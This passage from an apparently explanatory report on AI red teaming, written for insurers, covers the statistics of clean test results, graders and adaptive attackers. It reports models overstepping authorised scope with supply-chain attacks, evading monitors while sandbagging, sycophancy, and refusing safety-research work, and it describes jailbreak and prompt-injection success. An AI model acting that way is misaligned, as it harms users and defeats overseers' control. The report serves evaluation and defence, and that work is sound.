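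Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent consulted someone would have rated it well.

The main limitation, as AISI acknowledges, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside one, partly because of earlier incidents, including an AISI hacking exercise that led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The 29.2% also measures what the model did without the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses, which are meant to block this kind of activity, so an insurer should not read it as the failure rate of the product on sale.

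Deliberate deception is harder still to test for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models, acting as coding assistants at an AI company, would try to sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. None of the models could reliably tell the test material from records of real use. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part. They list the limited range of scenarios as one weakness of their study.

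Such a result also calls for caution because a model may be able to underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and monitored its written reasoning for signs of it. OpenAI reports that Astra could remain undetected, and that it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when assigned to carry out sabotage. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it deceives people on its own initiative. But if a model ever did, the same monitors might miss it.

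### A launch that test results stopped

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article in the Italian technology publication Punto Informatico, links the decision to the behaviour AISI had found in Astra.

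Feffer and colleagues had found no case of a developer withholding a model in the six exercises they examined, so this decision to withhold one is a notable departure. Such consequences make testing valuable to an insurer. Still, these accounts are second-hand, and the insurer would want to see the test design and the failure rate before giving the decision much weight.

OpenAI later released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that its public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks. Such guardrails reduce the danger from a model that strays, but they are not evidence that it has stopped straying.

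### How failures get through

A failure can reach users because nobody tested for it, because a test missed it, or because managers went ahead with the launch despite a warning. The resulting harm looks much the same from outside, but each cause needs a different fix. Adding tests helps when nobody tested for the failure. If a test missed it, that test needs to be improved. A larger red team would not have helped if managers already had a warning and overrode it.

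In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy and had overridden a warning about the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

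OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-deployment tests tracked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, but a model can also flatter users who mean no harm. Its broader evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it.

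The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers. That trial relied on the same sort of rating. Because people tend to enjoy agreement, the agreeable answers may well have raised the trial's score when they should have lowered it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and has since called this the wrong decision.

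The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a launch and give more weight to testers' judgement even when the metrics look good.

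The last of these promises is the hardest to keep, because a vague feeling is weak evidence and a company that stopped every launch over one would release very little. But the testers' unease could have prompted a small next step, such as spending a day finding out what felt off. Outsiders have reason to ask for testers' comments as well as their scores, because a report with only the scores would have made this update look fine.

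### Two tests, opposite rankings

A model can pass one test for a failure and still show that failure in another, as OpenAI's Astra did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation to measure whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian technology firm noze, gives the results as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0.0% for Astra. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks outside its scope more than four times as often as Sol.

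Both results can be correct because OpenAI's test imitated the Hugging Face incident, while AISI's simulation gave the model a different opportunity to misbehave. Skill may also explain part of the gap, since Sol may have been as willing to attempt a supply-chain attack but less able to complete one. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

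OpenAI disclosed the conflicting evidence, but it was easy to miss. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card describes independent tests with simulated supply-chain attacks, while the launch announcement omits them. Socket, a software security vendor, has an interest in such stories, but the complaint is fair. An underwriter who read only the announcement would have seen the 0% and missed the finding that qualified it.

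When OpenAI released the model, it kept the classifiers in place and monitored the model's use of tools for signs of misbehaviour. These measures don't remove the tendency, so the product's safety depends on them working.

Information about earlier incidents helped AISI to assess the model, and AISI believes that it can scale up the method considerably. But it says that spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models is an urgent and open technical question. OpenAI's evaluation had the same limitation, since it too began with a past incident.

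### What red teams find readily, sometimes and rarely

The ratings below are judgements. Nobody can calculate what share of failures red teams catch, because that would require a count of the ones they missed.

| Kind of failure | How red teams find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Readily | A short exchange can provoke it, and graders recognise most of it on sight; specialist subjects need experts |
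| Private data in an agent's replies | Readily | Testers can plant invented records and search for them, provided they also try hidden instructions |
| Private data lost through surrounding software | Sometimes | The scope must include the whole system, and the team needs conventional security skills |
| Unauthorised actions under attack | Readily | Logs record the action, and attacks that worked on one model often work on another; the most resistant models require many more attempts |
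| Overstepping of scope with no attacker | Sometimes | The test has to recreate the circumstances that tempt the agent, and two reasonable tests can disagree |
| Harmful advice over long conversations | Sometimes | Role-play can expose bad replies, but it is brief, and experts are still working out what counts as failure |
| Sycophancy and other shifts in tone | Rarely | No adversary is involved, each reply may look harmless, and users may reward the behaviour |
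| Deliberate deception | Rarely | The model may conceal it from monitors or behave better when it recognises a test |
| Failures without precedent | Rarely | Testers tend to start from incidents they already know about |

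## How much does a clean result prove?

The red team attacked the shop's refund agent 300 times and never obtained a wrongful refund. If one attack had worked, and had worked again when the testers repeated it, the shop would know that its agent can pay out money it doesn't owe. No number of failed attacks can show that the agent can't do this. A clean result can only put an upper bound on how common successful attacks are likely to be, and that bound is often higher than people expect.

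### The rule of three

Suppose that the attacks are independent and that each has the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that one attack fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

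Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

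For the refund agent, 3/300 gives an upper bound of 1% per attack. With 200 attacks a year, the clean result is compatible with two successful attacks a year. If the shop wants a bound of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean attempts. The scoping sheet allows up to half an hour for each attempt, so the work could take 15,000 hours. Three testers working 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years, and the shop would probably have replaced the model by then.

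The 95% means that a clean result would have been unlikely if the true rate were above 1%. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

The upper bound is also not an estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution may backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". Suppose the shop already has an older agent, and one attack in 200 succeeds against it. A manager who compared this 0.5% rate with the new agent's upper bound of 1% would keep the older agent, even though the new one could easily be much safer.

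If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the upper bound would have risen only to about 1.6%. A single failure therefore barely changes the estimated frequency, but it shows that the failure is possible and gives the engineers something to fix.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

An underwriter usually has some opinion of a system before reading the red team's report. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should move that opinion. Kaur works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company that might benefit if buyers demanded more rigorous tests. But Kaur claims no new mathematics, and readers can check the algebra.

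Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and fails at a rate p, or it is acceptable and fails at some lower rate, which is half of p in most of the examples. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe system divided by the chance of one from the acceptable system:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The strength of a clean result depends on the ratio of an unsafe system's chance of passing to a safe system's. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence of safety, because both systems were equally likely to pass. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence. The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

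A test of 300 clean attempts is useful evidence about a common failure but almost none about a rare one. Suppose the underwriter thinks it equally likely that 1% or 0.5% of attacks on the refund agent succeed. After 300 clean attempts, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86 and the probability falls only to 46%.

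The table gives some of Kaur's results. The 520 prompts are the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts that bring the chance of passing below 5% | Clean prompts that cut the odds of "unsafe" tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
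| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand is therefore more likely than not to pass all 520 prompts. It would still have a 12.2% chance of a clean result on the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts.

Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. An underwriter should therefore be cautious about preferring one applicant to another based on a few hundred prompts.

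### The rate below which testing is hopeless

A failure that is half as common takes twice as many tests to check for, so testing for very rare failures becomes impractical. Kaur assumes a practical maximum of 100,000 independent tests and asks only that a clean result halve the odds that the system is unsafe. That is possible only for failure rates of about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. For rarer failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because those rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

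The figure of 100,000 independent tests is a reasonable assumption. The Gray Swan competition produced 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 80,000 per model, though many of those attempts must have resembled one another. Automated attackers could make more attempts. Ten times as many independent tests would lower the boundary tenfold.

A stricter grader can also help. If the shop's testers count every wrongful refund the model attempts, including those the payment tool blocks, they will be counting a more common event, whose absence is easier to establish. The shop would still have to connect this evidence about attempted refunds to actual losses.

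Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is the case when the unsafe rate in question is above about 0.13% for 520 prompts, or about 0.23% for the shop's 300 attempts. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result is expected, whereas one failure would roughly double the odds that the system is unsafe.

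Kaur finds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because one failure in 520 would also count in the system's favour, since an unsafe system should have failed about five times and an acceptable one two or three. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result the stronger, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison also concerns only how often a system fails. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that a system can fail, and that a clean result is nearly worthless as evidence that it cannot.

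### The cost of a mistake

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Launching an unsafe agent does harm, but so does delaying a good one. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory, which is to launch only if the expected loss from launching is no greater than the expected loss from waiting. If an unsafe launch would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the system is unsafe must be 1/L or lower.

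A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as a delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to approve the launch. That takes 915 clean tests if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

If the shop starts from even odds, its ratio of 0.22 justifies launching only if an unsafe launch would cost no more than about four and a half times as much as a delay. That might be true of wrongful refunds at $2,000 each, but it is very unlikely to be true of a mass leak of customer data, which costs a thousand times as much. The shop could therefore reasonably decide that the same 300 attempts are enough for wrongful refunds but far too few for a data leak.

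The starting odds matter as much as the costs. An underwriter who already thinks the agent is ten times more likely to be acceptable than unsafe would need a ratio of only 0.1 in the regulator's case, or 458 tests instead of 915. But that initial confidence needs its own evidence, because otherwise the shop could save money on testing just by being optimistic.

### When 300 attempts count as fewer

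All these calculations assume independent attempts. If a tester tells the same story about a lost parcel 25 times and changes only the product, the 25 attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of similar attempts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by the design effect.

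Suppose the shop's 300 attempts consisted of 12 stories with 25 variations each, and the correlation within each story was only 0.1. The design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample about 88, so the upper bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur regards this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation statistically when the exact bound matters. Large automated tests are particularly prone to this problem. Ofcom's fictional exercise turned handwritten prompts into 10,000 variations. If there were 100 originals and the correlation was again 0.1, those 10,000 prompts would be equivalent to only about 900 independent ones.

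Counting prompts instead of responses can also mislead readers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts led to problematic answers in about half of its responses. Users receive individual responses, but an outsider cannot work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

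The problem is more extreme with a campaign, which counts as one trial however many messages it contains. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the messages as separate trials. Setting n = 1 in (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 0.95, so a single failed campaign leaves an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another would succeed.

### Positive controls

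One clean campaign can still be good evidence if the team is known to be good at finding faults. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones (an acceptable system need not be perfect). The likelihood ratio for a clean campaign is then (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the unsafe failure rate were 0.1%.

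Another team also breaks 90% of unsafe systems, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones as well. Its ratio is 0.67, and five clean campaigns by this team are weaker evidence than one by the first. Kaur invented the percentages, but they illustrate that a high attack success rate is not enough to recommend a red team, because a team that can break anything doesn't help to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

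To measure how often a red team finds a real fault, the client needs a positive control, a system known to be faulty. The shop could plant a weakness in ten copies of its agent, mix them with ordinary copies and give them all to the red team without saying which is which. If the team found the weakness in nine, the client could have some confidence in its clean result on the real agent. If it found only two, the likelihood ratio for a clean campaign could be no better than 0.8, however many hours the team had spent. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

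Positive controls can overstate a red team's detection rate. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a model that recognises a test may hide the kind of fault that the control displayed openly. How often the team would break an acceptable system is also hard to measure, because someone would first have to establish that a system is acceptable.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that would let readers check these points. A shortened version for the refund agent might look like this.

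| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Failure and threat model | A wrongful refund to a dishonest customer working alone |
| Trial unit | One separate attempt of up to 30 minutes |
| Trials and failures | 300 trials, 0 failures |
| Similarity of attempts | Unknown; the testers kept no list of the stories they used |
| 95% upper bound | 0.99% per attempt if the attempts were independent, higher if not |
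| Detection rate on a faulty system | Unknown; no positive control |
| Success rate on an acceptable system | Unknown |
| Evidence required | A likelihood ratio, with the costs and starting odds behind it; the shop chose none before the test |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100 independent attempts of this kind succeed |

Testers already have most of this information or could easily record it. Yet in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none that described how far the trials depended on one another. For a failure probably too rare to test for, the template calls for an open statement that clean results cannot certify the system, along with the other evidence the developer is using.

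### Can testers forecast failures they have not seen?

Kaur's limits apply to tests that record only a pass or a fail for each trial. Testers can learn more from a prompt by repeating it, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one response to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000.

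A prompt that fails today may therefore have a small chance of working tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method that uses those small chances to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, and plot them on a scale where the extreme values should fall on a straight line.
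3. Extend the line to predict the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

With 1,000 prompts, for example, testers can see how the probability rises from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%. They then project the rise to the top 0.001%, or the worst prompt in 100,000.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% came that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method gave false reassurance by underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

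Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. This is a serious weakness for red teaming, since adapting is most of what a skilled attacker does. The researchers also tested their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample. And if none of the shop's attacks ever worked in repeated trials, there would be no probabilities to fit a line to.

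Angell and colleagues address one of these problems, the number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. They alter a model's internal workings so that it misbehaves often, collect its responses, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. But the method needs access to the model's internal parameters, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have, and they tested it only on single exchanges.

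They also found that the probability depends heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, an innocent-looking paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond if a customer words the same request differently.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. Its method breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and so on, four steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method concentrates tests on the prompts that pass each step, and it needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate such probabilities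 on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive replies, which vary by degree, whereas a wrongful refund either happens or doesn't, unless the shop can find some measure of how close the agent came to paying. Their prompts were also artificial strings produced with the help of another model, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

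Even a sample of real traffic doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimated failure rates from such a sample. Its estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that the previous rate would continue.

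These methods can cover failures that are too rare for pass-or-fail testing, but only by replacing the missing trials with assumptions about future prompts. They seem most useful to a developer who can inspect the model and has a large record of ordinary use. The shop can't inspect the model, has no such record and is worried about thieves who adapt, so the rule of three suits it better: the estimate is cruder but relies on fewer assumptions.

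### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced these limits long before AI red teaming. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing could not establish that software met this requirement.

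For an observer who knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same number of hours again before its first failure. To give even odds of a billion further hours, testers would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. After 300 failed attacks, an observer with no other information should think there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 300 will succeed. The shop will face that many real attacks in 18 months, so the same estimate applies to that period if those attacks resemble the test.

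Other evidence can make an observer more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it rarely helps enough. Suppose a developer has used the same method on ten earlier products and all ten were safe. For an observer who initially knew nothing about the method, the probability that the next product will be safe is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be. A long clean test increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aircraft software requires. If testers run a program for a thousand hours without a failure and conclude that it will probably last a million, nearly all of their confidence must come from what they believed before the test.

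After a repair, the evidence supports less confidence than the formulas suggest, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. If the shop changes its agent in response to a red team's findings, it cannot simply add the clean attempts from before the change to those from after it.

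Cheaper computing has since made far longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. An automated red team with an unreliable grader has the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

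One of their suggestions is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely so heavily on the software. In 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. The shop could do something similar by having the payment tool check for a matching order itself, regardless of the model's output. A wrongful refund would then require both the model and the check to fail. But the shop could not just multiply the two failure rates, because the same trick, such as a forged order record, might defeat both.

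## Why might a system that passed still fail in use?

Even if the shop had paid for enough clean attempts on its refund agent to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the bound would apply only to attacks like those in the test, on the agent as it was at the time, scored by the same graders. The shop and its insurer want to know how the agent will handle next year's customers and thieves, and even a very large test can be misleading about that.

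### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can try something else after failing, but a fixed list of attacks stays the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, measured how much difference this makes for 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that such papers usually test a defence with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that has little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence.

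Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 defences. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and revise it, and held a competition with more than 500 people. They beat all 12 defences, and most of the attack success rates were above 90%. For two defences against prompt injection, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Competition participants made 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring system.

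These figures don't predict what would happen to the shop. The researchers tested each defence on its own, while a commercial product may combine several. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much computing power it takes to beat. A dishonest customer is unlikely to use that much. But the study shows that a defence can stop nearly every old attack and almost no new ones, so a high score on old attacks doesn't establish that a defence will stop new ones.

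Starting each of the 300 attempts afresh in the shop's test kept them independent, but it also prevented the testers from learning from one attempt to the next, which is how a determined attacker makes progress. No single attack had more than half an hour to develop, even though the whole test may have taken 150 hours.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold rise in the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert effort, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only these two models and one kind of request, help with biological weapons, which is among the most heavily defended. AISI found much less progress for other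 kinds of misuse and for models that anyone can download.

More recent figures don't show a further rise in the time needed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, May 2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so the difference between them means little, but a patient attacker could still spend that long on either task.

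Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show how much a result depends on who is attacking. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI used publicly known techniques to test four leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1,500 attacks on each (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

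A pass on FAR.AI's tests does not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol resists universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company's blog, reports from OpenAI's system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those particular attacks before the launch, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, and that seems the right way to use it. An insurer could turn down an applicant whose system fails against public techniques, but a pass is only weak evidence that a system would withstand experts who invent their own.

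The best remedy is to add testers who adapt as they learn. The shop could tell a small team how its defences work and give it a week to attack them. The whole week counts as one trial, so this would supplement the 300 separate attempts, and its value would depend on how often the team finds planted faults. The team should also report how long a successful attack took to develop, so the shop can compare that with what a thief stands to gain. Seven hours is a lot of work for one $2,000 refund, but not for a method that produces one every day. The team still cannot predict which attacks people will invent after it leaves.

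### Test prompts and real messages

Standard sets of harmful prompts don't look much like the messages people send to chatbots. Kaur compared two of the best-known sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations, using one measure of similarity in wording and another of similarity in meaning. The test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 on either measure for similarity to the real queries. Using both sets doesn't solve the problem, because they cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of attacks.

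As Kaur notes, this comparison doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks. The real queries came from ordinary users, and attacks ought to look different from requests for recipes and homework help. Measuring the gap would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing test sets. That seems right, since another thousand invented prompts wouldn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

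A mismatch can matter a great deal even if it affects only one kind of attack. Suppose that 60 of the shop's 200 real attacks each year involve gift cards, but only one of the 300 test attempts did. Suppose also that half of all gift-card attacks succeed and no others do. The test then has an even chance of producing a clean result. If it does, the rule of three would give an upper bound of two successful attacks a year, but the shop would suffer about 30. More generally, Kaur notes that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test inputs resemble the real ones.

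Developers' own tests can have the same gap, because developers put more effort into defending against some requests than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, uses this to explain a familiar pattern in which a new model looks very robust in its safety document, but people post toxic replies from it within days. Both can be accurate if the document concentrates on weapons and the public is asking about something else.

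A narrow test also can't distinguish a model that avoids a harm from one that has learned to refuse certain wordings. To tell them apart, Kaur recommends that an independent body keep a collection of attacks that developers cannot see, and that developers report how much more often these succeed than familiar ones. A large gap would suggest that the model has learned to refuse familiar wordings rather than to avoid the harm.

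Testers still have to imagine held-out attacks, which lose their value once developers have seen them. Testers can instead start from records of real use. OpenAI did this for Astra by simulating its deployment with internal traffic from staff using its coding agent, Codex. This traffic is realistic, but OpenAI's engineers are not a shop's customers and have no reason to steal from it. The shop could keep its own record of suspicious conversations and give it to the next red team, although this would contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

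### Graders and definitions

The shop learns little from even a realistic attack if the grader scores the reply wrongly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

For example, Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older method. But they collected 392 responses to each request with the new method and scored the most promising one, while they collected only one response with the older method. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful one about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave harmful requests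 to a related model without using a jailbreak. When they took 50 responses to each request, they got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. The most successful of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different grader. Much of the success credited to jailbreaks may therefore have come from repeated sampling.

Grading errors cause trouble even when the tests are otherwise identical. The measured rate depends on the true rate and on two properties of the grader:

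measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If these rates differ between two systems, the safer one can get the worse score. Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents and runs 1,000 attacks on each. The grader catches 90% of real failures for both, but agent A tends to repeat the customer's demand before declining it, and the grader often mistakes this for agreement.

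| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 100 | 200 |
| Real successes that the grader catches | 90 | 180 |
| Attacks that really fail | 900 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Failed attacks that the grader flags | 180 | 16 |
| Measured attack success rate | 27.0% | 19.6% |

Agent B fails twice as often as agent A, but the shop would buy agent B. Similar mistakes happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study whose graders frequently misjudged one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Even a grader that is equally accurate overall on both systems can still distort the comparison. In an example from the paper, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

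Sometimes a test defines harm poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, with seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten helpfully would have scored as thoroughly unsafe.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the Instant version did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. OpenAI had also removed the prompts that all its models handled safely. That makes sense for comparing its own models, but the scores can't be compared with anyone else's results on the full set.

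The remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, separately for each system. The shop can then estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

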